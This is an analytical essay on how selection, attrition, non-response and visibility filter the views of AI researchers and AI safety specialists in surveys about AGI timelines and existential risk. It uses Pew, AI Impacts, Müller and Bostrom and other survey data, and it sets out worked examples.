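# Selection effects in who works on AI and AI safety, and how they distort the picture of expert opinion

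## How choosing a field filters opinion

A selection effect is a difference between a group and a wider population caused by how people came to be in the group. Gym members are fitter than their neighbours, partly because exercise works and partly because fit people join gyms. Opinions can differ between groups for the same reason. People often decide whether to work on artificial intelligence (AI) based on what they already believe about technology, and employers and universities then choose among them. The experts who are asked about the dangers of AI have therefore already been filtered by these choices.

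The two most relevant lines of work are capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and AI safety, which is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The technical core of AI safety is alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue intended goals. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though each survey defines it differently. The most serious worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

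People who build AI, people who work on its safety and the general public give very different answers about its dangers. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In contrast, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2023, reports in its *FAQ* on the survey that respondents gave a median of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. Safety specialists are much more pessimistic. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median estimate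 of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, among 59 people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk.

At the summit the mean answer was 34%, well above the median, because nine of the 59 people put the risk at 70% or more. A few very high answers can raise the mean, which is the average of all the answers, much more than the median, which is the middle answer.

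The surveys ask different questions, so the gaps between these figures are not exact measures of disagreement. The pattern is still odd, because if technical knowledge determined opinion, the people who build AI and the people who try to make it safe ought to give similar answers, and the public different ones.

### Entry, exit, response and visibility

Selection on entry is one of four filters between what trained people believe and what readers hear. It occurs when people with certain beliefs join a field more often than others do. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how this can skew forecasts of human-level AI. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and a sense of how technology has developed in the past. People who are optimistic about progress are more likely to go into AI, so the field would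 lean towards early dates even if its members had learned nothing there.

Optimism in that argument means expecting AI soon, not expecting it to go well. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to work on either capabilities or safety. Someone who expects it soon may go into capabilities research if the prospect excites them, or into safety if it frightens them. Entry also does not depend on a single belief. In the introduction to a 2026 interview about off-the-record talks with researchers at leading AI companies, Qureshi lists motives ranging from real optimism for humanity to a belief in building its worthy successor. Qureshi also notes that researchers acknowledge the risks and build anyway.

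A field can also lean toward one opinion even if nobody joined it because of that opinion. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and most respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same percentages would have put the overall figure at about 50% instead of 56%.

Choosing a field can filter opinion even when everyone is rational and honest. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on an online forum, argues this using a hypothetical world of perfectly rational researchers who share the same values and starting beliefs. By luck, they come across different evidence. Each then picks the field where further research looks most valuable, and a field looks more valuable to those who accept its premises, so its members will believe those premises more than outsiders do. A commenter objected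 that, by Aumann's agreement theorem, rational people who share starting beliefs and know each other to be rational cannot go on disagreeing, so the differences caused by luck should disappear. The essay's author replied that this would require everyone to share every belief faster than anyone formed new ones. The reply seems right for actual careers, since people commonly pick a field long before they have talked to everyone who picked another.

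Selection on exit means that people with certain beliefs leave a field or an employer more often than others do. A capabilities researcher who comes to fear the technology may resign, and a safety researcher who decides that the danger is small has little reason to stay. People also leave a line of inquiry before it becomes a job. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's model of this. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim; those who find it weak drop out, and the rest stay for the next round. If 1,000 people start and each of five rounds convinces 80% of its listeners, whether or not the claim is true, then 410 people hear the fifth round and 328 of them are convinced. Among people who have heard the whole case, 80% are believers. If all 1,000 had heard every round and reacted the same way, only about a third would have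 accepted every step.

In this model, believers have another reason to feel secure. Four in five of the people who heard any given step found it convincing, so each sceptic seems to have got an easy step wrong. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought much the same would happen if people heard all the arguments at different rates and lost patience with the case as a whole.

Surveys add another filter, non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who were invited but did not. Müller and Bostrom addressed this problem in the survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which they ran more than a decade earlier. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and let them quote his refusal. They worried that others who thought human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea,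 had stayed away for the same reason, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. One, from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, expected human-level AI earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. The other two, from a list of leading AI researchers, expected it earlier than both the mean and the median of their group. These answers give no sign that many sceptics had stayed silent, but 25 of the 28 still did not respond, and people as hostile as Dreyfus are presumably the least likely to answer a reminder.

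The remaining filter is selective visibility, meaning that people publish, repeat or report some opinions within a group more often than others. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A commenter on the forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* pointed out that guests on AI safety podcasts, and people who use the term at all, tend to have higher estimates than people who do neither. Researchers who think the risk is negligible seldom put a figure on it, so a list of published figures leaves them out.

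### Two fields from one population

An invented example shows how much selection on entry alone can shape opinion within a field. Among 1,000 people with the training to work on AI, 600 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. Capabilities research recruits 20% of the least worried group, 15% of the middle group and 5% of the most worried. Safety research recruits 0.5%, 5% and 30% of the same groups.

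| Estimate of the risk | All trained people | Join capabilities research | Join safety | Join neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 120 | 3 | 477 |
| 10% | 300 | 45 | 15 | 240 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 48 | 782 |
| Mean estimate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 34% | 7.8% |
| Median estimate | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

In capabilities research, 120 people answer 1%, 45 answer 10% and 5 answer 50%, so the mean is (120 × 1 + 45 × 10 + 5 × 50) ÷ 170, or 4.8%. In safety, the mean is (3 × 1 + 15 × 10 + 30 × 50) ÷ 48, or 34%, about seven times as high. The medians differ even more, at 1% and 50%. These gaps come entirely from who chose each field, since nobody has changed their mind, learned anything or adjusted an answer to please an employer.

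Selection moves the safety figure much further than the capabilities figure because the ratio between recruitment rates is much larger in safety. Capabilities research is four times as likely to recruit a person from the calmest group as one from the most worried, while safety research is sixty times as likely to recruit a person from the most worried group as one from the calmest. A small field that appeals strongly to a minority can end up much further from the views of the population it came from than a large field with broad appeal can, though in this example the large field also shifts, towards complacency.

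The safety mean happens to be close to the 34% from the 2026 summit. This is not evidence about the summit, because the recruitment rates are made up and other rates would give almost any mean between 1% and 50%.

Combining the two fields does not undo the selection. Their 218 members average 11.3%, compared with 8.6% for the population, and a conference panel with equal numbers from each field would average nearly 20%. AI Impacts points out that sorting people into groups by opinion does not in itself bias a total, but that bias arises when the groups contribute different numbers of predictions. Here, the 782 people who joined neither field contribute none, because nobody thinks to ask them.

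Survey non-response can then distort the figures again, in either direction. Suppose that about a quarter of the 170 capabilities researchers answer a questionnaire about catastrophe: 24 of the 120 calmest, 15 of the 45 in the middle and 3 of the 5 most worried. Their mean is 7.7%, which overstates the profession's worry by more than half. It is also close to the population mean, but only because the error from non-response happens to offset the error from who chose the field.

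### Learning, money and social pressure

Selection is only one way to produce such a gap. Another is a learning effect, in which people change their opinions because of what they find out in a field. Capabilities researchers may be calm because they know how their systems work, while safety researchers may be worried because they have studied how such systems fail. Social pressure from colleagues could also produce the gap, as could money and status, since researchers have a reason to think AI is safe if their salaries depend on building it, or to think the danger is grave if their grants depend on it. Some gaps between surveys are only framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by the wording of a question or the format of the answer.

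McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of experts in private business. Perhaps people who distrust companies stay in universities. People inside companies may also see precautions that outsiders miss, judge their employers more kindly because of the pay, or avoid criticism because it is unwelcome at work. These figures fit all of these explanations equally well, and a single survey can rarely separate them. A filter for general enthusiasm about AI is less likely, because it should affect every answer, and experts and the public hardly differed on some questions. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, while 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information.

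To tell selection from learning, a researcher would have to survey the same people before they chose a field and again some years later. If future safety researchers already hold different views as students, selection explains that part of the gap. If the groups' views diverge only later, something within the fields caused the change, but it could be money or pressure rather than learning. A further test is to present the arguments to randomly chosen people who have no stake in them. Trammell expects that most of them would remain unpersuaded if filtering had produced the apparent agreement. If learning had produced it, their views should move towards those of the specialists.

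If money shapes people's opinions after they enter a field, those opinions should shift when they change employer or when the field's source of funds changes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Sponsorship may have biased the researchers' judgement, but companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would be selection on entry again, this time of studies. Following the same scientists from one sponsor to another would help to separate the two explanations.

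If social pressure produces the apparent agreement in a field, people's anonymous answers should differ from their signed ones. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reviews evidence that peer reviewers rate research more favourably when the findings support their prior beliefs. It also describes a loop in which self-censorship discourages challenges, creating an appearance of consensus that discourages further challenges. Selection on entry would not create a gap between anonymous and signed answers, because people who joined a field out of conviction would say the same thing in both.

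None of these tests shows who is right. Goldman thinks a layperson's best guide to that may be experts' record of past predictions, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can judge today. For example, few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but everyone there will know on the day. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, but forecasts of nearer events can be scored. Researchers can also compare experts' forecasts of those events with those of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. Superforecasters did not choose AI as a career, but they did choose forecasting, which may bring its own leanings.

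### What a profession thinks and what is true

How much selection matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Selection on entry causes no error in a report of what a profession thinks. The capabilities researchers in the example have a mean estimate of 4.8%, and a newspaper could accurately report this as their view. A survey would get this figure wrong only if the researchers who answered differed from those who did not. Because no reliable count of American AI experts exists to weight the answers against, McClain and colleagues present their results as the views of only the experts who responded.

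Deciding who belongs to the field can be harder than getting its members to answer a survey. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a report of one survey of safety specialists, doubted that a "representative sample" of the field meant anything definite. Such a sample could count everyone who has done any safety work equally, give more weight to people with influence, or favour people whose judgement the reader respects. Each would give a different picture of what the field thinks.

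Selection on entry matters a great deal for inferring what is true from a field's opinions. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose 90% of a field would believe its central claim whether or not the claim were true, because few non-believers care to join. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so learning that 90% of the field believes the claim should not change an outsider's opinion of it.

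A lower share of believers can be stronger evidence for a claim. In another field, a randomly chosen member might believe a claim with probability 30% if it were true and 5% if it were false. Meeting one believer there gives a ratio of 6, which would move an outsider from a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 40% (odds of 6 to 9). Believers are a minority in this field even if they are right, but their agreement is still much stronger evidence than the 90% was.

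Goldman used the same arithmetic to ask how much a second expert adds to a first. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. Once an outsider knows that X believes H, the belief of Y adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is as likely to share X's belief when it is false as when it is true, Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and a hundred more people like Y add no evidence. The extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, but someone who follows X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, is just as uninformative. Selection on entry can have the same effect without a guru or any contact between the experts, since everyone in a field that admits only believers will agree, however many there are. In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady argued that Goldman's broader principle,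 that experts who do not think independently add no weight, is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The result for equal probabilities still holds, because it is simple arithmetic. How often real experts come near that case is debatable, since a person's choice of whom to follow, or which field to enter, may itself reflect some skill in telling good claims from bad.

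*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a model in which a whole field can keep its believers regardless of the truth. Scientists belong to one of two schools, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Students keep their teacher's view for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist judges each candidate for tenure, and candidates who fail leave academia, so selection happens on exit. Unbiased evaluators refuse a candidate from the better school with probability α and one from the worse school with a somewhat higher probability, 1 − β, which the economists call the power of the science. The model then adds a slight favouritism, ε. It multiplies the chance of refusing a better-school candidate by 1 − ε if the evaluator belongs to that school and by 1 + ε if not, and adjusts the chance of granting tenure to a worse-school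 candidate correspondingly.

Without favouritism, the better school always wins eventually. With favouritism, it is sure to win only if power, 1 − β, is at least α + ε/(1 + ε). Below that level, the outcome depends on the starting numbers. In a science that refuses 50% of better-school candidates and 55% of worse-school ones, with a favouritism of 20%, the formulas put the threshold at about 37%. A better theory that starts with a smaller share of the tenured posts dies out. Akerlof and Michaillat cite the persistence of bloodletting into the 19th century as a historical case. Power seems very low for forecasts of a catastrophe that has not happened. But the model lets no tenured scientist change sides and describes universities, not companies, so it shows that a field can settle on a false view through ordinary hiring but leaves open whether any part of AI research has done so.

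When a head count tells an outsider little, the outsider can look at the arguments instead. Goldman allows that a novice who cannot judge the evidence may still notice which side answers the other's points and which repeatedly fails to. Raemon, commenting on Noosphere89's post, described becoming more concerned about AI over four years in roughly this way, because the critics he read did not seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence but argued that the filter limits their weight. People who drop out after the first round of arguments have little reason to study later ones, and those who could have written the best rebuttal may have gone to work on something else.

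## Early forecasts by AI and AGI researchers

An early attempt to measure selection on entry used forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI since 1950. They found 257, and 95 of these gave some kind of date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each dated prediction to a single year and reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. If they had been right, there would have been no gap between the two groups for selection to explain.

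The finding came from misreading a spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for one about who was an expert (Grace 2016). The column marked 62 predictions as resting on "expert authority", exactly the number of experts they had reported. But experts often give reasons instead, and non-experts often cite experts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error.

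### The MIRI dataset

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of the collection. The editors removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added some predictions they knew of, for a total of 65. Interpreting statements loosely, they recorded the earliest year by which each person had said human-level AI was more likely than not. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" is recorded as 2045. Someone who expects AI by 2020 but answers only a question about 2060 is recorded as 2060, so some people expected AI earlier than their recorded year.

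AI Impacts then sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls this sorting quick and imprecise. A colleague did most of it from his knowledge of the field and some web searches. He did not think he had looked at the forecast dates before sorting, though he probably knew some of them already. Grace also suspected he might have labelled people futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. In that case, early dates among futurists would partly result from how they were labelled.

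| Group, predictions since 2000 | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The median forecast of the AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than that of the other AI researchers. Eleven of the 13 AGI researchers (about 85%) gave an earlier year than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap is about five years between the two groups' earliest forecasters and at least 60 years between their latest. In Armstrong's recount of the predictions by group, 8% of AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of other AI researchers' predictions.

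### How much of the gap selection could explain

AI Impacts argues not only that optimists are more likely to enter AI, but also that AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely than their colleagues to move into AGI. Forecasts should therefore be earliest among AGI researchers, later among other AI researchers and latest among outsiders, which is the order in the table. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, because other people can check an explicit method for this bias. AI Impacts thought most AI forecasts depended heavily on judgement.

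If the effects of selection, over-optimism and better knowledge add up to the 18-year gap, and none of them pushes AGI researchers towards later dates, selection can account for at most 18 years. AI Impacts accordingly put the bias at no more than about two decades between AGI and other AI researchers, with several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders.

This limit assumes that expertise doesn't make people's forecasts later, which may be false. AI Impacts itself allows that expertise could work in either direction. If working on AGI taught people how hard it is and moved their dates ten years later, the other causes would have to add up to 28 years to leave a gap of 18. Comparing the two groups of researchers also can't reveal any leaning they share. Only a comparison with outsiders could do that, and the outsiders here are six people who are unusual in having a published view.

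AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias should be in the smaller group. Imagine 100 AI researchers whose forecasts average 2050, and suppose that ten of them, with an average of 2032, leave to work on AGI. The average of the other 90 rises only to 2052. The two groups' averages are now 20 years apart, and the smaller group's is 18 years from the original average. In general, if the group that leaves makes up a share *s* of the whole, its average differs from the original average by (1 − *s*) times the gap between the two groups. This rule is exact for averages but only approximate for medians.

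This step depends on the relative size of the two fields, not of the samples, which were nearly equal. Müller and Bostrom described the people pursuing general AI directly at the time as a small minority, so the condition probably held. But "bias" here means distance from the average forecast of all AI researchers. If that average was too late, the ten who left could be closer to the truth than those who stayed.

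Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. AI Impacts concluded that pooled forecasts were probably decades too early.

### Expertise, over-optimism and small numbers

Grace gives two other explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming before other people learn of it. They may also be over-optimistic about how long their own work will take, as people commonly are. If AGI researchers know more, an outsider should give their forecasts extra weight, but if selection or over-optimism produced the early dates, the outsider should discount them.

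She tried to tell the explanations apart by the shapes of the curves. Over-optimism might shorten every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would leave a group whose forecasts resembled the earlier part of the AI researchers' distribution, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. She concluded that all three would produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data. Counting from 2012, the median AI researcher expected to wait 39 years and the median AGI researcher 21, slightly more than half as long. Halving every waiting time would produce a small gap between the two groups' earliest forecasts and a large gap between their latest, as in the data. Selection that excluded people with very late dates could produce the same pattern.

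Another possible explanation on AI Impacts' list is wishful thinking. If people placed AI just within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should have expected a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was only −0.017. There is also a little evidence against expertise as an explanation. Technical knowledge should have set computer scientists apart, but AI Impacts notes that they and other academics gave fairly similar answers in a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. However, the survey had only 35 respondents, all of whom had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence.

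Later forecasts have moved much closer to the AGI researchers' dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power. This makes the AGI researchers of 2012 look better informed than AI Impacts supposed. It does not rule out a selection effect, since people who joined the field because they expected AI early will look well informed if AI does come early, whatever their reasons for expecting it.

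If the dates given by the 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers all came from the same distribution, at least 11 of the 13 AGI researchers' dates would be earlier than the other AI researchers' median roughly 3% to 6% of the time, depending on exactly where that median falls. AGI researchers therefore probably do tend to predict earlier dates. The size of the difference is much less certain, because replacing one or two people could shift either median by years. The futurist and "other" groups have only six people each, so their figures support little more than a guess.

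The forecasts are also less independent than they look. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that 27 people in the dataset came from a single series of interviews that Alexander Kruel began in 2011 and probably finished in 2012. Ten were AGI researchers and 13 were other AI researchers, so Kruel's choice of whom to approach seems to have shaped most of both groups.

The interviews do help address another problem, which is that AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier. That could by itself create a gap, because forecasters tended to place AI about the same number of years ahead whenever they spoke. Kruel put much the same question to everyone within a short period, and his AGI researchers still had a median of 2031, compared with 2062 for his AI researchers.

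### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Polls at conferences had already produced very different forecasts. In 2006, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, 41% of 123 respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% thought they never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI estimated when a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation. Their median answer was 2040. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the conference's participants as "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, so some of the difference between the forecasts may come from how the questions were framed.

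*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey that Müller and Bostrom gave to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where sceptics of easy progress were common. The second had attended two linked conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth of the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The survey asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-term outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (existential catastrophe).

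| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for an even chance | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI group again gave the earliest date, but it was only ten years earlier than the most cited authors' date. The groups differed more on what would follow. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level, while the most cited authors gave a median of 50%.

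Differences in response rates gave the AGI group extra influence on the overall results. Its members made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, and the overall median of 2040 matches theirs, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The Greek researchers were nearly half of those invited but only 15% of those who replied. Weighting each group by its share of invitations would lower the average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%. This assumes that the people who replied were typical of their group, which is doubtful when nine out of ten Greek researchers did not reply.

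People at the AGI conferences forecast early dates but were not especially optimistic about the results. They assigned a 28% probability to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an extremely bad one, while the most cited authors assigned 20% and 8%. People who join a field because they think AI is hugely important may well expect one extreme or the other.

Müller and Bostrom describe the groups that differed on bad outcomes as "theoretical" and "technical". "Theoretical" fits the philosophy conference group, but Müller and Bostrom also write that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Both of the more worried groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, so an interest in the two men's questions may explain the difference better than a lack of technical experience.

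The AI researcher Oren Etzioni publicly challenged the survey in 2016 by polling fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 responses. Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had not asked about threats. More than half of the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell himself was worried, although he had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

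Dafoe and Russell's figure covers only the 29 who replied out of the 100 most cited authors. About half of the 29 expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. Depending on the views of the 71 who did not reply, the share among all 100 could have been anywhere from about 15% to about 85%.

Following up with non-respondents did little to narrow this range. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Two of the 17 from the most-cited group did, as did one of the 11 from the philosophy conference. They left the AGI group out of the follow-up because it already seemed to lean towards early dates, and the Greek group because they could not tell which of its members had replied.

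Müller and Bostrom saw no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but the single reply from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than its group's median, though nine years earlier than the mean. The median is the better comparison because the questionnaire accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean. The two cited authors expected AI 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom compared only the answers about dates, so the follow-up offers no evidence on whether non-respondents were more or less worried about catastrophe.

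Some sceptics did answer the questionnaire. Almost 18% of respondents ticked a box saying no method would ever contribute to human-level AI. The invitation to the most cited authors had asked them to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. He thought any talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI.

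Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their published medians, so Dreyfus could have answered "never" for each of the dates without changing them. Seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and 28 did so for a 90% chance.

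## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's 170 replies came from people who had attended events that one of them organised or hosted. AI Impacts tries to avoid samples like this in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It takes names from the publication lists of leading AI conferences and writes to everyone it can reach. The results attract a lot of attention. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

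*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, two years after that survey closed. For the 2023 survey, the researchers collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or at one of five conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR specialise in machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. The researchers had working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2022 survey had gone only to a random half of the people who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 people (17%) responded.

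Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they answered. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. The payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, which made it harder for people to accept or refuse because of their views on risk. Everyone also received an advance notice and several reminders.

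To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers put most questions to a random subset of respondents, and they often gave different subsets different wordings. Because the subsets were random, their members should have held the same opinions on average. A large difference between their answers must therefore be a framing effect, not a selection effect.

Some of these differences were very large. One subset of respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and colleagues call high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another subset estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast was 2116. This 69-year gap is almost four times the gap between AGI researchers and other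 AI researchers in the MIRI dataset. Part of it may come from question order, since the second subset first considered several particular jobs. Even so, a gap between two groups of experts is weak evidence of selection if they answered differently worded questions.

### What the researchers said about extinction

All respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, assuming someone eventually builds it. Each also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

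| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

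The question about losing control produced the highest median, although it covers fewer cases than the general question above it, so a consistent person could not give it a higher probability. But the answers to the two questions differ less than their medians do. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give at least 10%. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about losing control, and a four-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance.

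Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts accepts that the answers don't show how much of that risk respondents attributed to extinction rather than to a permanent loss of power or some other disaster.

### Whether worried researchers answered more often

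After the 2023 results made headlines, several AI researchers objected that the survey leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many of the less worried researchers declined as he did, the respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole.

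AI Impacts replies that hardly anyone quit the survey after starting it. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% of respondents had left early and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question.

This reply doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who answered no questions and so don't count as respondents. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering a question. Of the rest, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share among everyone who opened the survey would be about 49%, just low enough to pull the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, because these people could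 see at most three pages of questions and only the third mentioned human extinction, so many had probably left before they reached it.

The reply is also much weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. Of that year's 738 respondents, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A year later the share was 38%. The people who didn't answer in 2022 could account for this whole apparent fall, but only if nearly all of them would have given less than 10%. If all of them had, the 2022 share would have been about 36%.

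Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run outcomes included that assumption, but the three extinction questions didn't, and respondents gave slightly higher probabilities in answer to those, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. His complaint is about what the answers mean, and his participation shows that the sample includes at least some critics.

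A more direct worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it included names, affiliations and links to earlier surveys, and some recipients must have recognised it. In 2022 Grace sent versions with different logos, including those of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and one version with no logo. All had response rates of 8% or 9% before the later reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation and sending it to small numbers of people.

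AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a group that should include nearly everyone who works on existential risk from AI. Even if everyone in that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 53% of the other respondents would still have done so.

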